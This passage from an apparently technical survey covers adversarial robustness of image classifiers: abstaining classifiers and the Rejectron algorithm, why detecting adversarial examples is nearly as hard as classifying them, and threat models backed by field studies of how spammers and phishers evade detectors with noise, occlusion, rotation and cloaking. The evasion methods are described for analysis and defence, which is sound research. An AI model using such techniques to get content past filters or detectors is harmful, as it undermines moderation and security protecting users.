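As in randomised smoothing, adding more noise improves results under attack but worsens them on unaltered inputs. With one base score, a standard deviation of 0.025 gave 91.2% on unaltered CIFAR-10 tests and 18.9% when the attacker raised the scores of outliers at 8/255. A standard deviation of 0.25 gave 58.8% and 50.5%. These attacks targeted only the base score underneath ROSS. Stoica and colleagues also attacked the complete method, at 4/255 and with five noisy copies, and found that attack weaker. Outsiders have often broken defences that survived their designers' own attacks, so the results under attack are best read as upper bounds.

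The attacks on HALO, RODEO and ROSS also start from an existing image and change it by at most 8/255. The evolutionary search of Nguyen and colleagues started from static and had no such limit. An attacker with that freedom can search the whole input space for an input that a detector accepts. A high AUROC near six image datasets does not rule out that such an input exists. The guarantees of Meinke and Hein and of Rashid and colleagues cover every input beyond some distance from the data, but an attacker can still search the wide region between the tested inputs and that distance.

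## Guarantees against arbitrary inputs: why a classifier must be able to abstain

A detector trained on some kinds of outliers isn't guaranteed to detect other kinds. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved a guarantee that holds for any test inputs, no matter how far they are from the training data or who chose them. It requires a classifier that can abstain and that sees the test inputs before deciding which ones to reject.

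### Two ways to defeat a classifier that always answers

Nobody can infer the correct label of an input that is far enough from the training data. Lung scans from before 2019 include no cases of COVID-19, so two rules that fit those scans equally well may label new scans differently. In the extreme case, every training example is the same image, so the data give the label of only that image, and the attacker can submit any other input.

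An attacker can also exploit the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose a classifier misclassifies one in a thousand ordinary images. An attacker who finds one of those images can submit it 10,000 times, and the error rate on these submissions is 100%. Better training makes mistakes harder to find, but an attacker needs only one. So a classifier that must always answer cannot guarantee a low error rate on arbitrary inputs.

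Abstention solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs because the classifier can reject any input whose label the training data do not determine. Classification with abstention is called selective classification, and it dates back to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. A selective classifier consists of an ordinary classifier *h* and a set *S* of inputs. It uses *h* to label inputs in *S* and rejects all others.

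Abstention is not enough if the designer fixes *S* in advance, because an attacker who finds one input in *S* that *h* gets wrong can submit it over and over. Each copy looks normal by itself, but 10,000 near-copies in one batch are suspicious. The learner therefore has to choose *S* after seeing the test inputs, though it doesn't need their labels. This setting is called transductive learning.

### Learning an interval

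Suppose the inputs are numbers, and the correct label is positive inside some unknown interval and negative outside it. The training examples are negative up to 30, positive from 40 to 60, and negative from 75. Everything between 40 and 60 must be positive, and everything below 30 or above 75 must be negative. The ends of the interval could be anywhere in the two gaps, so a learner that abstains between 30 and 40 and between 60 and 75, and labels everything else, makes no errors wherever the attacker puts the test inputs.

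If all the training examples are negative, as when a defender has no examples of the thing to be detected, the interval could lie between any two neighbouring training points. A learner that rejected every input in these gaps would reject almost every future input, including the ordinary ones. But if the learner answers "negative" everywhere, the attacker can put all the test inputs inside the interval.

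A learner that sees the test inputs can reject any gap that contains more than *k* of them and answer "negative" elsewhere. The interval contains no training point, so it fits inside a single gap, and the learner makes at most *k* errors. It rejects few ordinary inputs. If there are as many ordinary test inputs as training examples, the chance that a given gap holds more than 20 of them is about one in two million.

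### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues call the general version PQ learning, after the distribution *P* of the training inputs and the distribution *Q* of the test inputs. With $c(x)$ again the correct label, define

$$\mathrm{rej}_P = \Pr_{x \sim P}[x \notin S], \qquad \mathrm{err}_Q = \Pr_{x \sim Q}[x \in S \text{ and } h(x) \ne c(x)].$$

A PQ learner receives labelled examples from *P* and unlabelled ones from *Q*. For any *P* and *Q*, it must achieve $\mathrm{rej}_P + \mathrm{err}_Q \le \epsilon$ with probability at least 1 − δ. (Here ε is a tolerance for errors and rejections, not a perturbation budget.)

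It may seem odd to limit rejections on the training distribution instead of the test distribution. But if all the test inputs are unlike anything in training, the right response is to reject them all, so no fixed limit on test rejections could hold for every *Q*. The limit on *P* rules out the trivial learner that rejects everything. It also implies a limit on *Q* that depends on how far apart the two distributions are:

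$$\mathrm{rej}_Q \le \mathrm{rej}_P + \mathrm{TV}(P, Q),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to any one set of inputs. If an attacker supplies 30% of the test inputs and the rest come from *P*, a learner that rejects 2% of ordinary inputs will reject at most 32% of the test inputs.

### How Rejectron works

The Rejectron algorithm achieves this. It assumes that the correct rule belongs to a known class of classifiers, such as all intervals, and searches for other members of the class that fit the training data just as well as *h*.

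1. Train *h* on the labelled examples, so that it gets all of them right.
2. Search the class for a rival that agrees with *h* on every training example and disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test batch, reject every input on which they disagree and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and let *h* label everything that is left.

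Ordinary training can carry out the search in step 2. The learner builds an artificial dataset in which each training input appears *n* + 1 times with the label *h* gives it, and each remaining test input appears once with the opposite label. A classifier that makes the fewest errors on this dataset can serve as the rival in step 2. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

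The limit on errors follows because the correct rule, which agrees with *h* on the training examples, is one of the possible rivals. If the accepted inputs that *h* got wrong made up more than a share ε of the test inputs, the correct rule would disagree with *h* on all of them, and the algorithm would not have stopped. An attacker who repeats one mistake 10,000 times therefore creates a large disagreement that the search can find.

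The limit on rejections holds because Rejectron never rejects a training example. Ordinary test inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples, and a rule built from so few classifiers is unlikely to accept every training example and still reject many ordinary inputs. A smaller ε allows more rounds, which reduces errors but may increase rejections.

The attacker may know the training data, *h* and the algorithm, and may have unlimited computing power. Even so, the attacker cannot make Rejectron reject most of the ordinary inputs in a batch by mixing in strange ones, because the limit on those rejections holds for every possible batch.

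### What the guarantee costs

How much data this takes depends on how flexible the class is. Its VC dimension, *d*, is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Intervals have a VC dimension of 2, because an interval can produce all four labellings of two points but cannot label three points positive, negative, positive. With *n* training examples and *n* test inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of errors in the batch and the share of ordinary inputs rejected are each at most

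$$\sqrt{\frac{2d \log_2 2n}{n}} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2 \frac{1}{\delta}.$$

For intervals, with *n* = 100,000 and δ = 1%, the bound is 2.7%. Apart from the logarithm, it shrinks as $\sqrt{d/n}$, so halving it takes about four times as much data. In ordinary learning, where the test inputs come from *P*, the error shrinks as *d*/*n*, so twice the data is enough.

No algorithm can improve on the square root in general. Suppose that ordinary inputs are whole numbers drawn uniformly from 1 to 160,000, while the attacker draws uniformly from 1 to 400. One unknown number among those 400 has a positive label, and every other number has a negative label. The class of possible labellings has a VC dimension of 1. A training set of 20,000 examples leaves about 353 of the 400 numbers unseen, probably including the one labelled positive. If the learner rejects these unseen numbers, it rejects 0.22% of ordinary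 inputs. If it labels them negative, its expected error rate on the attacker's inputs is also 0.22%, and labelling them positive would be far worse. Both rates are more than 40 times *d*/*n*, which is 0.005%. More unlabelled test inputs would not help, because they don't show which number has the positive label.

The guarantee also weakens quickly in the agnostic setting, where no classifier in the class is perfect. Suppose the best one is wrong on a share η of both the training and the test inputs. In the worst case, the error and rejection rates then add up to at least $\sqrt{\eta/8}$, which is 2.5% when η is only 0.5%. Rejectron's proven guarantee is much weaker. With the same η and unlimited data, it allows errors on 21% of test inputs and rejection of 40% of ordinary ones.

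### Repeated letters and traffic signs

Goldwasser and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten letters from EMNIST. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters and then simulated a spammer. For each letter, the spammer took one image that the classifier got wrong and submitted 3,000 copies, each with a single pixel changed by at most 4 brightness levels out of 256. Half of the test set was these copies, and the rest was ordinary letters.

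SelectiveNet, a leading selective classifier at the time, chooses what to reject without seeing the test set. On ordinary letters, it rejected 21.1% and had an error rate of 0.02%. On the spammer's test set, it rejected only slightly more, 24.0%, but had an error rate of 76.8%. That error rate presumably covers only the spammer's copies, since the other half of the set consisted of letters SelectiveNet almost always got right. In a second test that mixed in upper-case letters, its error rate was only 0.8%, because each upper-case letter looks unusual on its own.

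The alternative was a simplified version of URejectron, a variant of Rejectron that does not use the training labels. It trains one model to distinguish training inputs from test inputs and rejects any input that the model classifies as almost certainly a test input. With a suitable threshold, it made few errors on the test set and rejected few ordinary letters in both experiments. The spammer made this easy by using thousands of near-identical images, which are simple to pick out.

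URejectron did worse against other attacks. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (2021) describes a test of URejectron with a deep network on photographs of traffic signs. Images almost identical to clean test images got past the rejection rule and caused many errors. *Two Heads are Better than One* (2023) reports that the approach also did poorly under a strong attack designed for transductive defences. Neither result contradicts the theorem, which assumes a perfect search for rivals. Training a network to separate two sets of photographs only approximates that search, so the proof does not apply.

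### Where the premises fail

The theorem assumes that the correct label of an input never changes. This is reasonable for detecting illegal images if the law depends only on what the image shows, but not if the law itself changes between training and use. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error when labels do change. Suppose the best single classifier for both periods is wrong on 1% of training inputs and 1% of test inputs, and no classifier in the class does better than 1% on the training inputs. A learner that may reject 10% of ordinary inputs is then guaranteed an error rate of at most about 21%. Allowing it to reject 20% lowers this bound to 11%.

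The theorem also assumes that every input has a correct label. That holds for a question such as "is this image illegal?", since static is not illegal, but it fails for a classifier that must choose between cat, dog and ship, since static is none of these. Rejectron rejects an input only when classifiers that fit the training data disagree about it. If those classifiers all label a patch of static "cat", Rejectron will accept it.

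Test inputs must arrive in batches, too. This suits a website that can review a day's uploads together and take some down afterwards, but not a car that must react to a sign immediately. The PQ version of the guarantee covers future inputs as long as they come from the same *Q*. However, an attacker who learns *S* can change *Q* by finding an input in *S* that the classifier gets wrong and submitting it repeatedly. The defender then has to collect a new batch and choose *S* again.

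Even within a batch, the guarantee limits the share of errors but does not rule them out. For intervals, it permits about 2,700 errors in a batch of 100,000. This is useful against spammers, who need volume, but not against someone who needs to get a single malicious file past a filter.

Finally, the defender needs a known class that contains the correct rule and has a modest VC dimension. Nobody knows such a class for photographs. The VC dimension of a neural network is typically at least as large as its number of parameters. With *d* = 1,000,000, the formula requires about 6.7 billion labelled examples, and as many test inputs, to bring the bound down to 10%. For modern networks, the theorem is therefore more useful as a reason to use abstention and unlabelled test inputs than as a source of numerical bounds.

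### Can a computer do this efficiently?

Rejectron uses a procedure that finds the classifier with the fewest errors on any dataset. Finding that classifier is intractable in the worst case for many simple classes, so researchers looked for learners that avoid this step. One approach, testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), has a weaker requirement. The learner either accepts the whole test set and labels it accurately or rejects all of it, and it must accept with high probability if the test inputs come from the training distribution.

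In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved that an efficient TDS learner can be turned into an efficient PQ learner when the training distribution can be anything. The converse was already known. The new result holds even though rejecting all inputs at once, as a TDS learner may, looks much easier than judging each input, as a PQ learner must.

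If the TDS learner accepts the test set, its classifier is accurate there, and the PQ learner can use it without rejecting anything. If it rejects, it has told a set of *m* test inputs apart from a set of *m* training inputs. Replace the training inputs with test inputs one at a time, and at some step the learner's chance of accepting must fall by at least about 1/*m* of the total drop. That step gives a test for single inputs which is slightly better than guessing. Klivans and colleagues combine many such weak tests to divide the input space into regions of three kinds:

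- regions where the TDS learner accepts, which keep its classifier;
- regions that contain almost only test inputs, which the PQ learner rejects;
- regions that contain almost no test inputs, where any label will do because errors there are rare.

The equivalence means that TDS learning is hard too, because earlier work had shown that PQ learning is hard. Even for halfspaces, the linear two-class classifiers used in early spam filters, an efficient learner of either kind would solve a long-standing problem that most researchers believe is intractable. One of the two known ways around this is an efficient PQ learner for halfspaces by Klivans and colleagues, which can request labels for inputs it chooses before it sees the test set.

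The other way is to assume a particular, well-behaved training distribution, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues do. Their method first learns a classifier *h* with outputs 0 and 1. It then looks for a polynomial *p* for which the average of $h(x)\,p(x)$ on the test inputs is much larger than the average of $h(x)\,|p(x)|$ on the training inputs. This gap means that the test inputs are concentrated in a region where training inputs are rare. The method rejects the inputs where $h(x)\,|p(x)|$ is above some threshold and repeats the search, also with 1 − *h* in place of *h*. Every round removes a far larger share of the test inputs than of the training distribution, so few ordinary inputs are lost. The method is called Chow filtering after the Chow parameters, which are the averages of *h* multiplied by simple products of the input values.

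The improvement is large for some classes, such as rules of the form "A and B, or C and D and E, or …" with *s* clauses on *v* yes-or-no variables. When the training inputs are uniformly random, the running time falls from about $v^{\sqrt{s}}$ to about $v^{\log^2 s}$, ignoring constants and smaller factors in the exponents. But uniformly random images are just noise, and no comparable description of the distribution of photographs exists, so these results are still far from applying to image classifiers.

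### Knowing when to stop

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron from single answers to sequences of actions. The learner imitates an expert, such as a driver. It receives the expert's situations and actions from a training environment, but only the situations from the test environment, as in dashcam footage without a record of the steering. It has to produce a policy for choosing actions and a rule for when to stop. The policy should rarely stop in the training environment, and in the test environment it should do about as well as the expert until it stops.

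Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, picks one policy that matches every recorded action and a small set of other matching policies, called validators. It follows the chosen policy until any validator disagrees, then stops. Running Rejectron separately at each of *H* steps would multiply the data needed by *H*<sup>2</sup>. SeqRejectron avoids this by checking whole trajectories, and the number of validators does not depend on *H*.

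In this setting the environment changes, but no attacker studies the policy and then picks each situation. The measure of success also excludes what happens after the policy stops. That is reasonable for a car that can pull over at the edge of a snowstorm, but not for one in the fast lane of a motorway, where stopping is itself dangerous.

### Detecting small perturbations

Abstention helps much less against small changes to single images. After early attempts to classify attacked images correctly failed, many researchers tried the seemingly easier task of detecting them and declining to answer. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers and bypassed them all. Six were much less effective than believed even against an attacker who did not know about the detector. Against an attacker with full knowledge, five gave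 no protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

One detection method added an eleventh class to a digit classifier and retrained the classifier on attacked images. The retrained classifier caught 98.5% of attacks aimed at the original. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained classifier directly, they succeeded every time, and the average l2 length of the perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

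Another detector was a separate network that labelled each image natural or adversarial. Carlini and Wagner combined it with the classifier into a single function with eleven scores, in which the eleventh was the highest whenever the detector labelled the image adversarial. An ordinary attack that gave a wrong digit the highest score therefore fooled both the classifier and the detector. This attack also succeeded every time, with perturbations of average length 2.31.

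Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a general reason to expect such failures. Call a detector robust on an image *x* at distance ε if it labels *x* correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of *x*. Tramèr showed how to turn it into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2. Given an input $\hat{x}$:

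1. Run the detector. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects, search for any input within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ that the detector accepts, and use the label of that input.

Suppose the attacker has moved *x* by at most ε/2 to reach $\hat{x}$. The search in step 2 must succeed, because the detector accepts *x*, which is within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from *x*, so the detector's label for it is correct. Error-correcting codes work on the same principle, since a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

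A classifier robust to perturbations up to ε/2 can likewise be turned into a detector robust to perturbations up to ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier labels any point within ε/2 of it differently. This conversion also requires a point halfway between any two inputs, which exists under the l2 and l-infinity norms.

Neither construction is practical, because nobody can search a whole norm ball around an image for a large network. But neither needs extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data, rather than computation, limits robust classifiers. A surprising claim about a detector therefore deserves as much doubt as the equivalent claim about a classifier. Bartoldson and colleagues' later results support Tramèr's argument about data only in part, because their gains took more computation as well as more data, though they used the extra computation for training rather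 than for a search at test time.

Tramèr applied the reduction to 14 published detectors. The published results for 12 of them implied that a classifier far better than any known one exists. The table gives five examples, with classifier accuracies as of 2021.

| Data and norm | Detector's budget | Detector's implied robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l2 | 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
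| CIFAR-10, l2 | 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |

Most of the 14 papers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that were not designed to evade detection. One did use adaptive attacks, on MNIST with an l2 budget of 8.9, but that budget exceeds the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. A competent attacker could have replaced the digit with a different one, so the attacks must have been weak.

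The check also applies to newer results. The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has 75.3% robust accuracy at 8/255, so a detector claimed to have robust accuracy well above 75% at 16/255 would imply a classifier more robust than that model. Certified results, which cannot be overstated, fit the reduction closely. The best certified classifier that Tramèr cites reached 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and the best certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

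The factor of two means that a detector may withstand perturbations twice as large as a classifier can, so abstention has some value against small perturbations. The reduction does not prove that robust detection is impossible, and a good robust classifier would yield a good detector, at least in principle. The reduction also leaves open whether detection is easier to compute, because the classifier it produces may take too long to run in practice.

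The reduction requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so that two distances of ε/2 add up to at most ε. The usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, does not obey it. The reduction applies even less to arbitrary inputs, since an image of static, for example, has no original *x* whose label the classifier could recover. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) notes that the reduction does not apply to its own setting, in which attackers with limited computing power may submit anything and the defender is judged by how often it flags inputs overall. The reduction also does not apply to Rejectron, which judges inputs as a batch and guarantees only that errors will be a small share of the batch.

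## Threat models: which attacker each definition describes

Attackers differ in what they need an input to do. A spammer's email has to carry an advertisement, while a thief with a stolen phone needs only an input that unlocks it. In a 2018 critique of the field, Gilmer and colleagues called the set of inputs available to an attacker the action space, and described five kinds of action space. They argued that research on small perturbations had concentrated on the one kind for which they could find no real attacker.

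### Five action spaces

Under the strictest rules, the attacker may make only indistinguishable perturbations. The attacker receives an ordinary input, such as a random photograph from the test set, and may change it only in ways that a person could not detect by comparing the two versions. A small norm ball roughly approximates the set of allowed changes.

Content-preserving perturbations also start from a given input, but they can be obvious as long as the content survives. Pirates who stream boxing matches can make such changes because their customers, who want to watch the fight and will put up with odd cropping, are in effect on the attacker's side. Someone who posts an intimate picture to harass its subject can also alter it visibly, as long as viewers can still recognise the person.

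An attacker who needs a non-suspicious input can make it from scratch, as long as it looks real to anyone watching. Suppose several people are banned from a building. Cameras check every face against a list, and guards who do not know the banned faces watch for strange behaviour. Any of the banned people can try to get in, wearing any disguise that passes for a real, uncovered face. The guards never see the face underneath, so the disguise can differ from it by any amount.

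Content-constrained inputs must carry a payload but may look as strange as the attacker likes. Spam has to deliver its advertisement, and malware has to run on the victim's computer. A spammer can use any wording or picture that gets past the filter, unlike a pirate, who has to show one particular match.

An attacker with unconstrained inputs may submit anything. A thief can show a stolen phone's camera a photograph, a mask or an abstract pattern, because nobody else is looking. Visitors banned from a building would have the same freedom if it had no guards. Fooling images are mainly useful to such attackers.

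All four of the wider spaces include small changes too. An attacker who fails with an invisible change can therefore try a visible one.

### Starting points and turns

Robust accuracy describes an attacker who has to start from a random test image. The leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench withstands AutoAttack on 75.3% of test images, so this attacker succeeds about a quarter of the time. An attacker who can choose among ten random images has a 94% chance that at least one will work. A spammer who can advertise with any picture has this kind of choice, and a test of a spam filter should allow for it.

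The order of moves also matters. If the attacker commits to a method first, the defender can collect examples and train on them, which is called a reactive defence. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a filter that D. Sculley and two colleagues designed to catch deliberately misspelled spam. The filter would still fail in the worst case, but it targeted a trick that spammers were using at the time. Researchers who study norm balls usually seek a proactive defence, which must withstand attacks that nobody has designed yet.

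In practice, attackers and defenders often take turns adapting to each other. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, simulated this with handwritten digits. In each round, they tuned an image generator to fool the current classifier, added 80,000 of its images to the training data, and retrained the classifier until it classified almost all of them correctly. A newly tuned generator could still fool the retrained classifier with more than 80% of its images, even after 30 rounds.

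That simulation gave the attacker unlimited attempts without penalty. A social network might ban an account the first time it uploads a forbidden picture, so the attacker would lose an account with each failed attempt and learn little from it.

### Knocking over the stop sign

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that someone would want to attack and where the change had to be invisible, but did not find one. In many cases subtlety would help the attacker by making the attack easier to deny or letting it go on longer, but it was not necessary. Meanwhile, well over fifty recent papers had tested defences under norm limits, and many claimed a security benefit.

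The most common example in those papers was a stop sign, altered so that a self-driving car fails to recognise it. An attacker who wants to cause a crash doesn't need to keep the alteration small. Covering the sign with a bag or knocking it over is much easier, takes no knowledge of machine learning, and works in any light and from any angle. Designers of self-driving cars have to deal with missing signs anyway, since wind blows signs over and some junctions lack signs they should have. They also have to deal with pedestrians wearing pictures of road signs on their T-shirts.

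Later tests on commercial cars gave another reason for doubt. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that commercial systems commonly remember a sign, once detected, until the car has passed it. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the system might detect it. If an attack has a 90% chance of working at each of 20 such moments, and the moments are independent, it has only a 12% chance of hiding the sign throughout. Memory should help attacks that make a car detect a sign that isn't there, because a single false detection may be enough.

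Two other examples fail because somebody checks the result. One paper imagined a licence plate that a traffic camera misreads. A driver who gets someone else's ticket can contest it, and a person will then look at the photograph. A clear spray that makes the plate unreadable in photographs would defeat that person too. Another paper imagined a cheque that a bank's software reads as a larger amount. The bank will reverse the payment sooner if the picture of the cheque shows a different amount, so ordinary forgery may work better.

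*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed well-known "real-world" attacks, mostly from a public catalogue kept by the US non-profit MITRE. It found that some would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted, and that defenders could have largely prevented others by means outside machine learning. Academics had carried out some of the attacks, and it was unclear who else would want to.

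### Submitting unaltered images

Gilmer and colleagues also proposed the test-set attack as a simple check for any threat model. The attacker submits ordinary, unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Many defences against small perturbations make this attack easier because they raise the error rate on unaltered images. The RobustBench leader misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and the best ordinary model 0.5%, so the attack takes about 16 tries on average against the robust model and 200 against the ordinary one. Most of the group concluded that a defence with a higher test error should count as less secure unless its designers can show otherwise.

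Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed, arguing in a separate subsection that a standard test set does not represent the conditions a deployed model will face. He also argued that the number of possible errors usually matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. Images made with the fast gradient sign method occupy a tiny part of the input space, but they fool most undefended models, and anyone who knows the method can make more.

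Goodfellow proposed choosing a model according to how often attackers are likely to be present. If a share *q* of the inputs are attacks, a model's overall error rate is

$$(1-q)\,e_{\text{clean}} + q\,e_{\text{attacked}},$$

where the two *e* terms are its error rates on unaltered and attacked inputs. In an example from the paper, one robust model was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. A second robust model was never the best choice. The same calculation for CIFAR-10 gives a similar threshold. The RobustBench leader has error rates of 6.4% and 24.7%. If the best ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong, the robust model is the better choice when attacks make up more than about 7.3% of the inputs.

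This is a better way to weigh the two kinds of error than test error alone. But the 24.7% applies only to attackers who stay within 8/255. If the real attackers crop, cover or redraw the picture, the formula should use the error rates for those attacks instead.

### What real attackers do

The most detailed field study of disguised images supports the critics. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Porn*, searched about four million images from two Chinese social networks for pornographic advertisements that had got past at least one of four commercial or open-source detectors. They found 4,353, of which 35.6% had got past all four.

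The disguises were easy to see, since the advertisers only needed customers to see what was on offer. Of the images, 48.9% had added noise, 34.8% had something covering part of the picture, 24.9% were at an angle and 19.0% were blurred. Changes of colour, added textures and transparent overlays were less common, and many images combined several methods. In a separate test on ordinary pornographic images, turning a picture by 45 degrees made it harder for two of the detectors to recognise, but a 90-degree turn made little difference.

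Yuan and colleagues also looked for nearly invisible perturbations among the images that had evaded all four detectors, and found none. To test their search tool, they made 200 such images with a standard gradient attack, and the tool found 196 of them. They concluded that the advertisers probably used a fixed set of tricks instead of gradients.

The advertisers also reused pictures. In one campaign, 1,238 of the 1,325 images were variants of the same one. Goldwasser and colleagues cite this study as a reason to go beyond small perturbations, and their method judges inputs in batches, which suits such a campaign.

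Evidence from phishing, in which attackers use fake websites to steal passwords, is similar. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) first searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 on which a security company's detector had been uncertain. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used decades-old tricks.

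They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and were the last to finish, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure an attacker's effort by the number of queries, which leaves out the attacker's time.

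A larger study found more evidence of subtle attacks. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 451,514 real phishing pages from 2021 to 2023. They hand-sorted 4,000 failures of four logo-matching detectors. In about 60%, the difference from the genuine page was visible, such as a missing or outdated logo, new colours, or "FACEBOOK" in capitals. In the other 40%, the logo looked much like the real one.

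Ji and colleagues suggest that some of these near-copies might be deliberate attacks, partly because most scored just below the detection threshold. This is weak evidence, because any good copy that a detector misses must score below the threshold, and ordinary resizing or compression could also push a copy's score just below it.

Newer evidence shows attackers avoiding the model. In Japanese data on 103 phishing campaigns, *PhishLumos* (2025) reports that automated tools could not retrieve the phishing content in 48.7% of cases in 2023 and 95.4% in 2024. A detector cannot classify content it does not receive. *How to Bypass Age Verification* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-recognition software, reports that teenagers do something similar with online age checks. Some fool the camera with a filter or a fake moustache, but they more often use a VPN (which hides their location)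 or find a site without age checks.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the finding of Apruzzese and colleagues for network intrusion detection systems. The features these systems measure depend on one another, so an attacker cannot change them freely, and outsiders usually cannot query the model.

This evidence doesn't rule out subtle attacks, since a successful one may leave nothing for investigators to notice. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the claim in their title. But every field study here found plenty of crude attacks that worked, and attackers who can succeed that way have little reason to try anything harder.

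### Where subtlety matters

Appearance does matter in some settings, such as phishing, where the page has to fool the victim as well as the detector. But the victim rarely has the genuine page open for comparison, so the phishing page only has to be non-suspicious. Capital letters in a logo may be enough to evade the detector without making the victim suspicious. Similarly, a television advertisement with a hidden command for a voice assistant has to sound innocent to the people in the room, but they have no original to compare it with.

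The case for small changes is stronger when a person reviews an image before a model acts on it. Suppose an office worker approves a scanned invoice for £100, and software then reads the amount and pays it. The worker would catch a crude alteration, so the attacker needs a scan that the worker reads as £100 and the software reads as £700. In the cheque example, the review instead comes after the mistake and helps to undo it.

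Even here, the attacker does not have to stay inside a norm ball. The worker sees only one version of the invoice and will not be surprised by a coffee stain, a crease or an unusual typeface. A norm guarantee would block some attacks on the software, but not attacks that use changes like these. It would be simpler to have the worker type in the approved amount and stop the payment if the software reads a different one.

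### The norm ball as a toy problem

According to the 2018 critique, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy originally intended the norm ball as a toy problem rather than a security model. They wanted a problem where progress would be easy to measure, because nobody has to relabel the altered images, and they hoped that a solution would also work for other problems.

By 2018, the best defences were trained directly on the attacks used to test them, and Gilmer and colleagues wrote that the resulting robustness did not seem to extend to other kinds of attack. Later tests by Kang and colleagues found that some robustness did carry over to other kinds of attack.

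The toy problem still has scientific uses. Goodfellow added a footnote to the critique saying that work on small perturbations is useful basic research if it reveals how deep networks behave, and that it may help security later. Much of what researchers know about decision boundaries and high-dimensional geometry comes from this work. The critique recommends presenting such research as a contribution to machine learning rather than to security.

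Exact rules also let readers catch bad experiments. An attacker with more freedom can do anything a more restricted one can, so a defence should never do better against the stronger attacker. If a paper reports the opposite, such as higher accuracy against white-box attacks than black-box ones, the stronger attack was not working properly. Gilmer and colleagues call this result hardness inversion.

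Gradient attacks can be a useful worst-case test even if criminals do not use them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker without gradients could follow a similar strategy by trying random changes and keeping the best. If a model withstands the strongest known search through a set of inputs, weaker searches of the same set should also fail. This result does not extend to inputs outside that set.

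*AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether AI models can autonomously break published defences against adversarial examples. It warns that these attacks are unlike the exploits common on the internet, so a model might do badly on the benchmark and still be good at ordinary hacking. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), which draws on experience of testing deployed systems, says it is unclear how the usual norm-bounded threat model applies to such systems.

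### Matching defences to attackers

Many useful defences work outside the classifier. A voice assistant can announce every command it receives, so that people in the room hear about any they did not give. A phone that also measures the depth of a face is harder to fool with a flat picture. A guard can compare a visitor with the photograph that the face-recognition system has matched. An attacker who has to impersonate a particular person would then need a disguise good enough to fool both the guard and the system.

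Limits on the number of attempts are easy to impose and work against many kinds of attack. If a system allows five tries, the test-set attack succeeds 28% of the time against a model with a 6.4% error rate and 2.5% of the time against one with a 0.5% error rate. A per-account limit is less effective if attackers have many accounts. The advertisers in the study by Yuan and colleagues used more than 3,500 accounts, many of them stolen from legitimate users.

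Large companies combine several of these measures. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam-detection system, whose first layers block attacks that depend on volume, such as repeated queries. Only a few cases reach the deep-learning models at the end. The system's response is also delayed and reflects several layers, so it is hard for attackers to tell what triggered it.

The table matches each action space to the defences that suit it.

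| Action space | Example | Main defence | Useful additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | An invoice that software misreads after a person has approved it | A norm guarantee for the software | A check against the amount the person approved |
| Content-preserving perturbation | An illegal stream of a boxing match | Invariance to visible changes, such as cropping and re-filming | User reports and human review |
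| Non-suspicious input | A disguised face at a guarded entrance | Human review of the match | A second sensor |
| Content-constrained input | Spam or malware | Rejection of unfamiliar inputs and of suspicious groups of similar ones | Rate limits, and retraining as new attacks appear |
| Unconstrained input | A stolen phone that unlocks by face | Rejection of anything that does not closely match the owner | A second sensor, such as a depth camera, and a limit on attempts |

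## Language models and game-playing systems: attacks without a natural norm

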